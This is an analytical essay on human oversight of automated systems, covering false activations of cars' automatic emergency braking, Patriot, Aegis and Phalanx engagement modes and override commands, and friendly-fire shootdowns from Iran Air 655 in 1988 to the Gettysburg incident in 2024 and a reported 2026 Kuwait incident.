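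None of this evidence comes from randomised trials. People who paid extra for AEB when it was optional may have been more careful drivers, and cars with it may have had better headlights. But two large studies both found a reduction of roughly half, and drivers take a second or more to start braking, which is a good physical reason to expect a large effect. I am less confident about pedestrians, where the estimates differ by a factor of almost three.

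Darkness may be part of the problem. IIHS found no clear benefit from pedestrian AEB on unlit roads at night, and NHTSA says that 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The American standard therefore has good reason to include tests in darkness, even though they are hard for cars to pass. Before any manufacturer had to comply, NHTSA estimated that the whole standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year.

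### Braking for nothing

Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, or about 1.4 million miles for each rear-end crash. If AEB prevents half of those crashes, it prevents one every 2.7 million miles. Suppose it also braked needlessly once every 100,000 miles, which is perhaps once in eight years for a typical driver. It would then brake needlessly 27 times for every crash it prevented.

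That could still be a good trade, because most needless braking is brief and harmless, while a rear-end crash at speed can kill. But a count of crashes in which the equipped car hits the one in front leaves out those in which the equipped car brakes needlessly and is hit from behind.

Regulators have mostly learned about false braking from complaints. NHTSA opened an investigation of Honda Accords and CR-Vs in 2022 after drivers reported that their cars braked with nothing in the way, and widened it in 2024 to nearly three million vehicles. In May 2023 it opened another into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* reported in November 2026 that some of those trucks had stopped completely in a traffic lane and that the investigation was still active. Truckers have also told regulators that guardrails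 on bends and the shadows of overpasses set off their brakes.

These complaints show that the problem is real but are a poor measure of how common it is. Many drivers won't report an isolated unexplained jolt, and some who do may have missed a hazard that the car detected. Measuring the true rate would require recordings from a representative sample of cars, including recordings of the many interventions that ended without a crash.

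### Hard, soft or cooperative

*Driving automation* (Young, Stanton and Harris, 2007) asked whether cars should follow Airbus's hard limits or Boeing's soft ones. The paper accepted hard automation for anti-lock brakes and stability control, because those systems need only data on what the vehicle is doing. Collision avoidance and speed limiting also depend on what the driver is trying to do, which a computer can easily misread.

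Their best example is intelligent speed adaptation, which keeps a car within the speed limit. A driver halfway past a slow vehicle sees an oncoming car and accelerates to get clear, but the limiter holds the car back. They argued that an override switch would not solve this, because finding it takes time, but that a pedal that gets stiffer above the limit would. Other people had rejected such a pedal because drivers could push through it.

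They also tried to settle the matter with accident records. Among serious accidents in modern airliners over about 20 years, they classed six Airbus and three Boeing accidents as automation-related. They admitted that this was a coarse comparison that ignored how many aircraft each company had in service. A worse problem is that all three Boeings were 757s or 767s, which have conventional controls without the 777's soft limits. Several of the Airbus accidents also began with confusion over autopilot modes rather than with a hard limit. The count therefore can't show which philosophy is safer.

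In 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, and someone then engaged the autopilot. The pilots pushed the nose down to continue their approach while the autopilot trimmed the tail to raise the nose. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The autopilot had kept working against the pilots even though their push plainly meant that they disagreed. Under Regulation 152, by contrast, a car's automatic braking has to give way when the driver steers or floors the accelerator in a way the car recognises.

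Young and colleagues preferred soft automation for driving but wanted to go further and design the machine as a teammate. They thought it should share information, resolve disagreements and notice the driver's habits, as airlines train crew members to do with each other. It would tell the driver what it was doing and adapt to the driver's style. For example, a car could use its radar to show the driver how soon it would reach the vehicle ahead, instead of keeping a safe distance itself.

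This is good advice for the minutes before an emergency, but it isn't much help in the last second, when there is no time to negotiate and a display can't replace the brakes if the driver is looking elsewhere. The AEB function closest to their idea adds force when the driver brakes too gently, because the driver has already shown what they want and the system helps them do it. When the driver does nothing, the system has to operate without that signal, and the crash figures suggest that braking is usually right.

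The UN's drafters avoided the switch problem by treating ordinary driving actions as the override. That is better than either of the designs Young and colleagues set out to compare, at least for a driver who is paying attention. The European Union later took a similar approach when it made speed adaptation compulsory on new cars. Drivers can exceed the system's limit by pressing the accelerator, so a driver overtaking a slow vehicle can still speed up to get clear.

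## What can a crew still stop when an air-defence weapon engages automatically?

A driver can cancel automatic braking by steering or accelerating. The crew of an air-defence weapon in automatic mode watches a screen, and to override the computer, someone must pick out the right target and press the right button. Whether this stops the engagement depends on how far it has gone.

Public documents describe three American systems in enough detail to follow an engagement from start to finish. Patriot is a land-based missile system that fires at aircraft, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a page by the Washington think tank CSIS. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and weapons, and can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. The weapons on Aegis ships include Phalanx, a short-range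 gun, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

### One engagement

During an air battle, a Patriot battery's crew sits in a cabin on the back of a truck, and nobody is at the radar or launchers. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an officer and an enlisted operator sit at the two consoles. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a 2004 presentation for an MIT course, Bertuccelli writes that the officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps and fires the missile.

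The radar detects the aircraft and the computer tracks it, whichever mode the crew has chosen. The battery then has to classify the aircraft with a label such as "friend", "unknown" or "hostile". To help with this, Patriot can send a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, a technique called identification, friend or foe. The crew can label aircraft by hand or leave it to the computer, and that setting is separate from the firing mode. In principle, a crew could identify every aircraft itself and still let the computer fire.

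The computer then ranks the targets. In semi-automatic mode, the crew selects one and orders the launch. In automatic mode, the computer selects the target and launches the missile while the crew mainly monitors. The radar guides the missile to the target, and the battery evaluates the result.

Phalanx has automatic and manual modes, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text. In manual mode, the computer still finds the target, classifies it as a threat and displays "recommend fire", but the operator fires the gun.

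| Step | Phalanx, manual | Patriot, semi-automatic | Either system, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Classification | Computer | Computer or crew, depending on the setting | Computer, unless a Patriot crew has chosen to do it |
| Threat ranking | Computer | Computer ranks, crew selects | Computer |
| Firing | Operator | Crew | Computer, unless somebody stops it |
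| Assessment | Computer | Computer | Computer |

"Manual" therefore means little more than that a person fires the weapon, though it used to mean much more. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight of the Second World War, described in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), calculated how far ahead of an aircraft to aim, but the gunner still had to find the aircraft, follow it by hand and decide to shoot.

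Aegis sailors control the system largely by writing rules. *Fire Control Systems*, another US Navy training text, calls these rules "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A statement might order the system to engage a target that has no friendly identification, is flying below 50 metres and is approaching faster than 250 metres per second. The crew can change the statements to suit the situation. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ships' manuals, also describes people entering doctrine by hand to adjust and select the combat system's automated reactions.

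Some ships without Aegis have a Ship Self-Defense System that links their separate radars and weapons. The crew can use it only for advice, and it then displays "recommend engage". In automatic mode it can fire the weapons, jam the incoming missile, launch decoys, or do several of these at once. Changing one setting therefore turns a system that advises the crew into one that acts unless they veto it.

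### Setting the criteria and stopping the fire

A Patriot crew settles much of an automatic engagement in advance, through the information it enters before any target appears. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), this includes the location and value of the places the unit has to defend, restricted zones, boundaries that protect friendly aircraft, and launch zones. The manual is old, and current software may differ.

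The crew also selects one of three weapon control statuses. Under "weapons hold", the battery fires only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", it fires only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not positively identified as a friend. An airliner that doesn't answer a military query might be labelled "unknown", which makes it a permitted target under "free" but not under "tight". A change of status can matter more than any later decision about a single shot, because it can change whether the battery may fire at any unidentified aircraft.

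If the computer chooses the wrong target, the operator can use one of three overrides:

- HOLD FIRE stops the engagement and sends a destruct command to any missile already flying towards the target.
- CEASE FIRE stops the engagement but lets a missile in flight carry on.
- ENGAGE HOLD prevents automatic launches against the target.

The command names are unhelpful because "cease" sounds at least as strong as "hold" in ordinary English, yet pressing CEASE FIRE after a mistaken launch does not save the aircraft. ENGAGE HOLD is most useful early on. An operator who is doubtful about one aircraft can use it to require a human decision for that aircraft and leave the rest of the battery in automatic mode, without being certain that the computer is wrong.

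The method of fire also affects how many missiles a crew may have to stop. In "shoot-look-shoot", the system fires one missile and waits for the result. In "salvo", it fires two as quickly as possible, so the crew has two to destroy if the engagement was a mistake.

A Phalanx operator can disengage a target with a manual override. This stops further firing, but rounds already in the air continue.

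### How long the crew has

A missile flying just above the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is fairly close. A radar can first detect it at roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere bending radar waves slightly downwards. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometres. A missile covers that in about 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 37 seconds at 750 metres per second.

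The crew gets only part of this time. A missile near the sea's surface is hard to distinguish from radar reflections off the waves, and a single reflection isn't enough to tell where an object is going. If a rotating radar passes over the target every two seconds and the computer needs four good measurements, tracking takes at least six seconds. Classification takes more time, because the system has to send a query, wait for an answer and compare the target's movements with its criteria. The interceptor then needs time to fly out while the missile keeps approaching.

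For a rough estimate, suppose detection, tracking and classification take 15 seconds in total. Suppose also that the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship, and that the crew needs three seconds to recognise a miss before firing again.

| Missile speed | Time from horizon to ship | Time to decide, with one shot | Time to decide, with a second shot in reserve |
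|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 64 s | 56 s |
| 750 m/s | 37 s | 15 s | 4 s |

A person has time to approve firing at the slower missile, but barely has time with the faster one unless the ship gives up its second shot. Even this generously assumes that the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon and that the launcher responds instantly. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* puts the total time from detecting an anti-ship missile to engaging it at less than a minute.

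These figures show how long the ship can wait before launching, but a weapon in automatic mode need not wait that long. If it launches as soon as classification ends, the crew can veto the launch only during those first 15 seconds, while the computer is still classifying the target. If the interceptor has a destruct command, as Patriot's does, the crew can also destroy it in flight. In this example, they have about 18 seconds to do so against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one.

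A designer could give the crew back some of the lost time by having the system announce its decision, wait until the last moment that still allowed two shots, and then fire unless somebody objected. Auto GCAS similarly waits until a pilot can barely avoid the ground before it intervenes. The crew would have nearly a minute to veto a launch against a single slow missile, with little added risk, but only four seconds against a fast one. In a large attack, each second of waiting might put the ship in more danger.

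A gun leaves much less time. If the gun's range is 2 kilometres, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second crosses it in under 7 seconds, and one travelling at 750 metres per second in under 3. The gun's radar may have tracked the missile for some time before it came into range, so the operator can act before firing starts. But Bode and Watts found that several close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take around six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode. That is very little time for an operator to notice that a symbol on a screen has the wrong label, which is harder than braking for an obstacle in plain sight.

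Patriot crews can have longer, depending on the threat. Bertuccelli estimated 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify and identify it, and another 20 to select a launcher and load the missile's data, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds before an interceptor launches. He put the flight time of the Iraqi Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and that of the longer-range Al Hussein at six to seven. His figures are rough, and the most uncertain is the time the crew needs to make a judgement. A crew that took the full minute would still have time to launch at an Al Hussein. On a ship, a subsonic missile would hit before the same 100-second sequence ended.

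### Many missiles at once

The case for automatic modes is strongest in a saturation attack, in which an enemy sends more missiles at once than the defenders can handle. Suppose eight missiles cross the horizon together at 300 metres per second, and the crew needs 10 seconds to approve each engagement. The crew can approve six in the 64 seconds available, but if the missiles fly at 750 metres per second, it has time for only one. The remaining missiles get through to the gun even though nobody on board has made a mistake. A computer could start all eight engagements at once if the ship had enough interceptors and could guide them.

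Navies came to this conclusion after losses. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles, and Bode and Watts trace the development of Phalanx to the alarm that followed. John Hawley, a Patriot expert whose work they cite, considers ballistic-missile engagements too complex and too short for people to take part directly. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that having a person approve each action can make a system work worse, citing ship self-defence at superhuman speeds.

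An officer could look at the whole picture and approve engaging all eight missiles together, since they are part of one attack, so this argument doesn't show that the computer must choose every target alone. Group approval takes perhaps 10 seconds instead of 80. If one of the eight tracks were an airliner, the officer would approve firing on it without having examined it, but the crew could first put ENGAGE HOLD on anything doubtful. Most of the military case is against approving shots one at a time, and it is weaker against approving fire on a whole raid at once.

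Bertuccelli suggested another reason why Patriot crews used automatic mode even when they knew the radar sometimes displayed false targets. He reasoned that a missed missile might kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly military aircraft would kill fewer than ten. A crew that believes this will accept many mistaken shots to avoid letting one missile through. But his comparison assumes that the missile carries a chemical or nuclear warhead or hits a crowd, and that the aircraft isn't an airliner. If the warhead is conventional and the aircraft carries 300 passengers, the same reasoning favours holding fire.

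### Approval in advance

Crews and commanders have two sorts of authority over an automatic weapon. One is to decide in advance where it may fire, at what sort of target and for how long. The other is to approve or stop an individual engagement in progress. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment in which people use it, and control through human–machine interaction during use.

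Governments can describe approval given in advance as if it were approval of each shot. In 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the British defence ministry, told Parliament that a person authorises every release of weapons. He added that the Phalanx gun was among the few systems that could acquire targets without a person, but a person still had to authorise it to fire. If he was including automatic mode, his statement is true only if switching on that mode counts as authorising whatever the gun fires at afterwards.

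Approving fire in advance can be very effective when the criteria fit only the intended targets. Hardly anything harmless flies towards a warship at 300 metres per second, 5 metres above the waves. A crew that approves firing at such objects in the open sea has made a real decision about them, and probably a better one than it could make with seven seconds left. The U.S. Navy has also adapted Phalanx to defend land bases against rockets and mortar shells. A shell's path is distinctive too, but friendly helicopters fly around a base, and there may be a town beyond the fence. British doctrine, which Bode and Watts quote, mentions rounds that self-destruct in the air and limits the gun's use in this role to very narrow parameters.

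Approval given in advance weakens over time, because the situation can change and the risk of a mistake accumulates. Suppose 20 aircraft an hour pass through a weapon's zone, and one harmless aircraft in a thousand meets its criteria. The chance that the weapon engages at least one harmless aircraft is about 4 per cent in two hours of automatic operation and about 62 per cent in 48 hours. The commander has approved the same criteria in both cases but taken a much larger risk in the second, so a sensible approval should include an expiry time. An officer also keeps much more authority by permitting one automatic engagement and then requiring a new decision than by permitting the weapon to fire until it runs out of ammunition.

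Giving the crew authority over each shot helps only if they can learn something the engagement criteria leave out. A person who has only the computer's information, such as a radar symbol and a missing transponder reply, will usually agree with its decision. A camera can provide more information: Thales, which makes the French Crotale system, says that its infrared camera lets an operator distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone when radar shows only that something is there. A radio call to a civilian controller could also help, if there were time to make it.

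### Watching the machine

Bode and Watts, who study international relations, examined 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. They argue that as computers took over more tasks, crews moved from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators have nothing to do most of the time, but may then have only a few seconds to understand the computer's assessment, determine whether it is wrong and stop the weapon. By comparison, Lufthansa's pilots and engineers needed almost an hour to work out which sensors were giving their aircraft false readings.

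The idea that a supervisor controls the weapon assumes that operators know enough about what is happening around them to make a judgement, and that they understand how the computer selects and ranks threats. An operator who lacks either kind of knowledge may have a working override but no sound basis for deciding when to use it.

Bode and Watts also distinguish a system that needs a person's approval from one that gives a person a limited time to object. They argue that the difference can disappear at high speed, because an operator who has three seconds to approve a recommendation is likely to approve it. Billings had the same worry about management by consent. But if the operator is distracted or dead, only the system that doesn't need approval will fire.

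Their catalogue is better evidence about machines than about crews. They compiled it from open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and warn that companies and governments may overstate or understate what a system does. They add that the rules under which crews operate are mostly secret, so crews may seldom use a weapon's automatic mode. A six-second response time shows that nobody could deliberate about a shot in that mode, but it doesn't show how often crews faced that situation or that an earlier crew would have deliberated better. A gunner with a Mark 14 sight fully controlled each shot, but he would probably have missed a missile travelling at 300 metres per second.

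Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has said that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control, according to a passage quoted by Bode and Watts. It reasoned that these weapons have tight parameters, work in fairly controlled environments, fire at munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. Bode and Watts reply that limits set in advance can't make up for a crew that can't question a particular target. They want international law to require that operators understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and that they are able to scrutinise the system's decisions rather than trust them.

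An automatic gun that responds in six seconds can't meet the last of those conditions for each shot. That is a good reason to object to the gun near an airfield, where a person with more time might recognise a friendly aircraft. It is a weaker reason on a ship in the open sea, where almost everything that meets the criteria is a missile and the override is the least useful of the campaign's four safeguards. Patriot is the harder case because it fires at crewed aircraft, often in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. Its operators can have a minute or more, so a mode that leaves out the human decision removes a check that they sometimes have time for.

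## What do mistaken shootdowns show about who should decide to fire?

A Patriot crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft even with time to check the target. On the night of 22 March 2003, soon after the invasion of Iraq began, a US Army battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot. Automation contributed to both losses, but people took part in both decisions. Naval captains, and apparently a fighter pilot, have made the same kind of mistake when they decided whether to fire.

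### The Tornado

The Tornado had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base after a mission over Iraq, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards them. The battery sent the coded friend-or-foe query and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for an attack on the battery, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The crew fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

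The RAF's board of inquiry found many causes. Programmers had based the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on missiles used worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, though the codes would have helped only if that part of the transponder still worked.

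The crew had little other information to check against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

How much the crew could have done depends on how long they had. The Ministry put it at about one minute. John Hawley, the US Army psychologist who led a study of the two shootdowns for the Army's air-defence commander, gave less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may start from different moments, such as when the track appeared and when the computer finished classifying it. A minute would have been enough time to ask the neighbouring battery's crew what they saw,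 but 10 seconds would barely have been enough to read the screen.

The crew might have avoided shooting down the Tornado by waiting, since the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may lose its radar. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

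The battery's engagement mode is unclear. The Ministry wrote that the battery was operating "autonomously", but it meant without a direct link to headquarters, and it wrote that the crew launched the missile. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traced both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If the crew did launch the missile at the Tornado, they approved a computer's mistake.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

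After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode and keep selecting targets, but a launcher could not fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were heading back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. One battery identified an incoming missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops the battery was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

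Hawley described that order differently. In his account, the tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," because he wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired without a further order. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that a ready launcher would do this.

The two accounts also disagree about what the crews saw. According to Central Command's summary, they mistook the jet for a missile, but Hawley wrote that radar interference had created a track where there was no missile. The Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor uses its own seeker as it nears the target, and with no ballistic missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the crews may never have known they were firing at an aircraft. Either way, the second battery's report was weaker confirmation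 than it seemed, because two radars of the same type can make the same error.

Neither account gives the time available for the decision, though a ballistic missile would have left very little. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley called the board's judgment hindsight, and Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

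The standby procedure was sensible, but it relied on a control meant for something else. The tactical director thought "ready" meant preparation, but in automatic mode it gave the system permission to fire. A control that displayed the track and prompted the operator to choose whether to engage it would have been much harder to use by accident.

### Two out of eleven

Hawley correctly reported that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the war were fratricides. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The percentage does not measure how likely a Patriot was to fire at a friendly aircraft flying past.

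That chance was far smaller. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000 flights. The Board estimated that the 60 or so batteries deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill somebody.

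The 18 per cent also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had successfully engaged 90 missiles instead of nine, with the same two mistakes, the figure would have been about 2 per cent. If Iraq had fired no missiles, it would have been 100 per cent. Patriot would have been equally dangerous to friendly aircraft in all three cases.

Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Even if each had the same independent chance of being a mistake, two mistakes in 11 (18 per cent) would be compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 52 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The 18 per cent is not an error rate for automatic mode either, because it is uncertain whether the Tornado engagement belongs in that category.

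Patriot also did the job the Army had deployed it to do, engaging all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, according to the Defense Science Board. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles harmed coalition forces. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Patriot did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Holding fire was presumably right in those cases, but the 18 per cent figure excludes them.

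### Crews trained to agree

The Defense Science Board blamed other problems as well as automation. The encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's airborne radar aircraft weren't sharing information well enough to give crews a common picture of the sky. The Board also found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

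When friendly flights so greatly outnumber enemy missiles, failure to answer the query is a poor sign of hostility. If only one friendly flight in a hundred failed to answer, there would still be 40 silent friendly flights for every enemy missile. Other criteria, such as speed and flight path, would then have to distinguish those flights from missiles almost perfectly, and the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for that.

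Hawley thought the cause lay much earlier, in Patriot's design. Engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where targets are harder to classify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army overconfident. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, and by his account nobody acted on it. He therefore had a stake in the explanation he gave in 2004, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions.

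Hawley called the design "undisciplined automation". Developers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, with little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the computer misclassified some tracks, but crews didn't learn this in training. They then misused the automation by relying on it more than its accuracy justified. He warned against blaming them too much, because they had done what the Army taught them to do. The British board considered the Patriot crew in the Tornado shootdown fully trained, whereas an Army board thought the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. Both judgments can be true, because a crew can complete all its required training even if that training is inadequate.

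By 2017 Hawley had concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He doubted that even good training would be enough for the job, which the general who commissioned his study described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

This complicates the Defense Science Board's recommendation that operators should have more control. According to the Ministry, a crew already had the decision to fire on the Tornado, and they agreed with the computer because they had almost no other information. However, the Board also asked for better displays, training and connections between systems.

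According to a December 2004 statement, the U.S. Army's changes included satellite radio links to give battalion command centres a better picture of the airspace. The Army later tried moving the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's cabin to a larger team at battalion headquarters, along with new software. Hawley wrote that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were "still all-too-frequent" when the Army tested these changes in 2006. He had warned beforehand that the unit wasn't learning the new system properly, so the test can't show whether the new arrangement would work with a well-trained team.

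Even so, Hawley still thought automatic engagement necessary against large salvos of ballistic missiles.

### When a person decides

People can make the same mistake even when the computer's information is correct. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and operators reported that it was descending towards the ship. The airliner didn't respond to radio warnings, and the captain authorised firing two missiles. They hit it about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard.

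The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing, and that the aircraft's transponder was sending a civilian code. The consoles showed altitude only as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings during a gun battle to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Hawley noted that human-factors specialists discussed the case widely, but that it did not appear in the Army's own human-factors documents on Patriot.

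Crews on Aegis ships have since made the opposite error, acting without information they should have had. In December 2024 the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts were in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and anti-ship missiles at them. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December, the captain of the cruiser *Gettysburg* decided to fire at what his crew had identified as a cruise missile. The target was an F/A-18 coming in to land on the carrier, and its two crew ejected before the missile hit. The cruiser soon fired at a second F/A-18. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind.

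Much of the equipment that should have identified the jets was failing. The friend-or-foe system had intermittent faults, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working, so they couldn't allow for the failure. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had repeatedly dropped out. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. As with the Tornado, a missing friendly reply was weak evidence, but here the fault was on the ship.

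The investigators still concluded that the captain's decision was wrong, given all the information available to him. Somebody called for a ceasefire, but the crew ignored the calls or didn't hear them. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which presumably means that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) cites a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Hawley found similar problems among Patriot crews, although the *Gettysburg*'s captain made the decision to fire himself.

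In the most recent case, the shooter may have been a fighter jet rather than a ship or a ground battery. At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a later Wall Street Journal report, based on three people familiar with initial reports, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down. According to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, the fighter may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

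Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* gives a similar account from its own sources, but Central Command would not comment while it was investigating. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (September 2026) reported that Congressional Research Service figures listed all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. No final report on the cause seems to have appeared.

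If the press accounts are right, one pilot mistook three F-15s for enemy aircraft in the same engagement. A fighter pilot can sometimes fly close enough to look at an aircraft, which a Patriot crew can't do. But a pilot who has taken one F-15 for an enemy is likely to see the others the same way, so the three shots would not have been independent judgements.

### Who could have stopped each shot

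The table separates classifying the target from authorising the shot, because the same person or machine often didn't do both.

| Case | Who classified the target | Who authorised the shot | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot's computer | The battery crew, on the Ministry of Defence's account | The crew, by waiting or asking another unit |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot's computers; two crews and the command centre accepted the result | The tactical director, perhaps without meaning to | The tactical director, including after launch, on the Army board's view |
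| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The ship's crew, against Aegis's altitude data | The captain | The captain, or an operator who corrected the altitude report |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | The ship's crew, with faulty identification equipment | The captain | The captain, or his crew if they had acted on the ceasefire calls |
| Kuwait, 2026 (unconfirmed) | Reportedly a fighter pilot | Reportedly the same pilot; any order from a controller is not public | The pilot, and possibly a controller |

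In at least four of these cases, and probably all five, a person gave an order or took an action that led to the shot. Requiring a person to approve each shot would therefore not, by itself, have prevented most of these losses. Automation also contributed to some of the losses. Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado, and automatic mode turned an order to prepare into a launch against the F/A-18.

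The cases differ in what would have corrected the mistake. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed a second source of information, or the nerve to wait. On the *Vincennes*, somebody needed to notice the correct altitude, which was already in the computer. On the *Gettysburg*, the captain needed to hear other people's objections in time. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director needed to know what mode his batteries were in. A second person with the same screen and expectations would have helped little in any of these cases.

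A pilot can also misidentify a Patriot battery. In 2003, a US F-16 pilot fired on one, believing it was an enemy missile system, according to the Defense Science Board. Nobody was hurt.

### The engagements nobody counts

These cases do not give an error rate for automatic engagement or for human approval. Comparing the two requires knowing how often crews used each arrangement, and public records contain mainly the disasters. Suppose automatic weapons had made two mistakes and people had made three. If there had been 100 automatic engagements and 1,000 human ones, the error rates would be 2 per cent for automatic weapons and 0.3 per cent for people. If the totals were reversed, the rates would be 0.2 per cent and 3 per cent, and automatic weapons would have the better record.

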